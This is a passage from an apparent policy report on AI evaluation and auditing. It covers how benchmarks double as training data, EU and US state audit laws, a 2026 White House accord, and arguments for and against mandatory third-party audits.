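Evaluation and capabilities work overlap most directly when developers use a test to train a model. A benchmark for agents already has the necessary tasks, containers and scorers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, the score serves as a reward, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Developers can therefore use a set of 1,000 programming tasks with good automatic scorers both to test models and to train them to program better.

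The same people often do both training and evaluation work. Micro1's experts work on both, and the track at NeurIPS accepts reinforcement learning environments and datasets meant to create new capabilities. A count of papers or spending on "evaluation" may therefore include work that makes models more capable. The risk is greatest for tests of dangerous skills, because training an agent on a realistic cyber range could teach it to attack networks.

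Developers still need tests they have not trained on, because otherwise they can't tell whether their training works. Suppose a company has 400 similar tasks and trains on only 200 of them. If the model then solves 90% of those but only 60% of the rest, much of its apparent progress does not carry over to new tasks. A company that trained on all 400 could not discover this and might choose a worse training method.

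Companies have a commercial reason to pay for good measurement of the skills they sell, but less reason to look for evidence that would delay a release. Outside funding therefore matters most for tests of dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and for checks of the company itself. Evaluators can keep sensitive tasks and scorers private, although a developer that runs the test on its own computers may still see them.

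### What the law requires and what companies have promised

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including with adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model fail. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

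The EU's AI Act does not generally require the developer to hire an outside auditor. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for independent outside evaluation but allows exceptions, including when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. In 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses such as hiring, but left these duties in place.

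The strongest audit requirement in the United States is at state level, in Illinois's SB 315. The bill requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It also sets rules for auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing results. Developers must publish a safety framework and update it annually. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws, and its staff advised on the wording of the Illinois bill.

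Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) also lists New York's RAISE Act among enacted laws. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that the Illinois law differs from California's and New York's transparency laws for frontier models because it requires audits.

California has passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to bring together working groups to develop standards for them, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state commission to study how to license auditors and recommend legislation.

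A federal law could go further. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, has a section on CAISI and, according to IAPP, would greatly expand the Illinois idea of outside audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also addresses the disputed question of whether federal law should override state laws, and that few of the many AI bills in Congress have made much progress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes such an override as a stated goal of the US government. If a weak federal law overrode state laws, developers could have fewer duties than they have now.

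The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, relies on promises from companies. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, which makes it hard to know what expertise the auditors will need.

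| Measure | Legal status in early December 2026 | Role of outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Binding | Developer must evaluate, but has no general duty to hire an auditor |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Independent evaluation, with exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Annual independent audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | Standards and a register for auditors |
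| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | Study of licensing for auditors |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft | Audits for large developers |

### Whether audits should be mandatory

A voluntary audit depends on the company's continued cooperation. Anthropic was able to drop one part of METR's assessment midway, and the British government's institute can't compel a company to share a model. A legal duty to allow audits could prevent a developer from withdrawing access when the findings become awkward. It would also apply to competitors, so a careful company would not lose time or reveal its weaknesses while its rivals avoided scrutiny.

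Voluntary disclosure also seems to be getting worse. *Frontier Lag* cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they publish. Part of the fall reflects new criteria and the addition of less open companies, so individual developers may not have become that much more secretive. But the scores give little reason to expect companies to become open unless they are required to.

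The main objection is that nobody yet knows how to do these audits reliably. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that tests often don't measure what assessors want them to, and that experts disagree about the key risks. A law that prescribes the method now could force auditors to keep running saturated benchmarks. It could also require more audits than the few qualified people can do.

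A badly designed requirement can also create work without changing behaviour. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to have much effect on employers. The paper warns that a poor system could protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, a company might point to a favourable audit after an accident even if the auditor never examined the risk that caused it.

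The scope of an audit is as important as whether one is required. A California State Assembly document on an earlier version of a bill defined one kind of "covered audit" as a check of whether an AI system complies with state law. A company could pass that check with inadequate safeguards if the law requires only that it publish a safety framework and follow it.

The Transparency Coalition argues that AI auditors would protect their reputations as financial auditors do, and cites the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts. But the risk to its reputation did not stop the firm from approving them, and investors learned of the problem too late. The United States responded in 2002 by creating a board to oversee auditors, which Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" would resemble.

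A law could avoid some of these problems by specifying auditors' rights without prescribing which tests they use. It could guarantee them access to staff, internal models and records, require publication of the main findings, and stop the company from ending an audit early. Auditors could then replace a test as soon as models became too capable for it. Regulators would still need enough expertise to recognise a poor audit, and CAISI would struggle to review many audits on its funding of $11 million a year.
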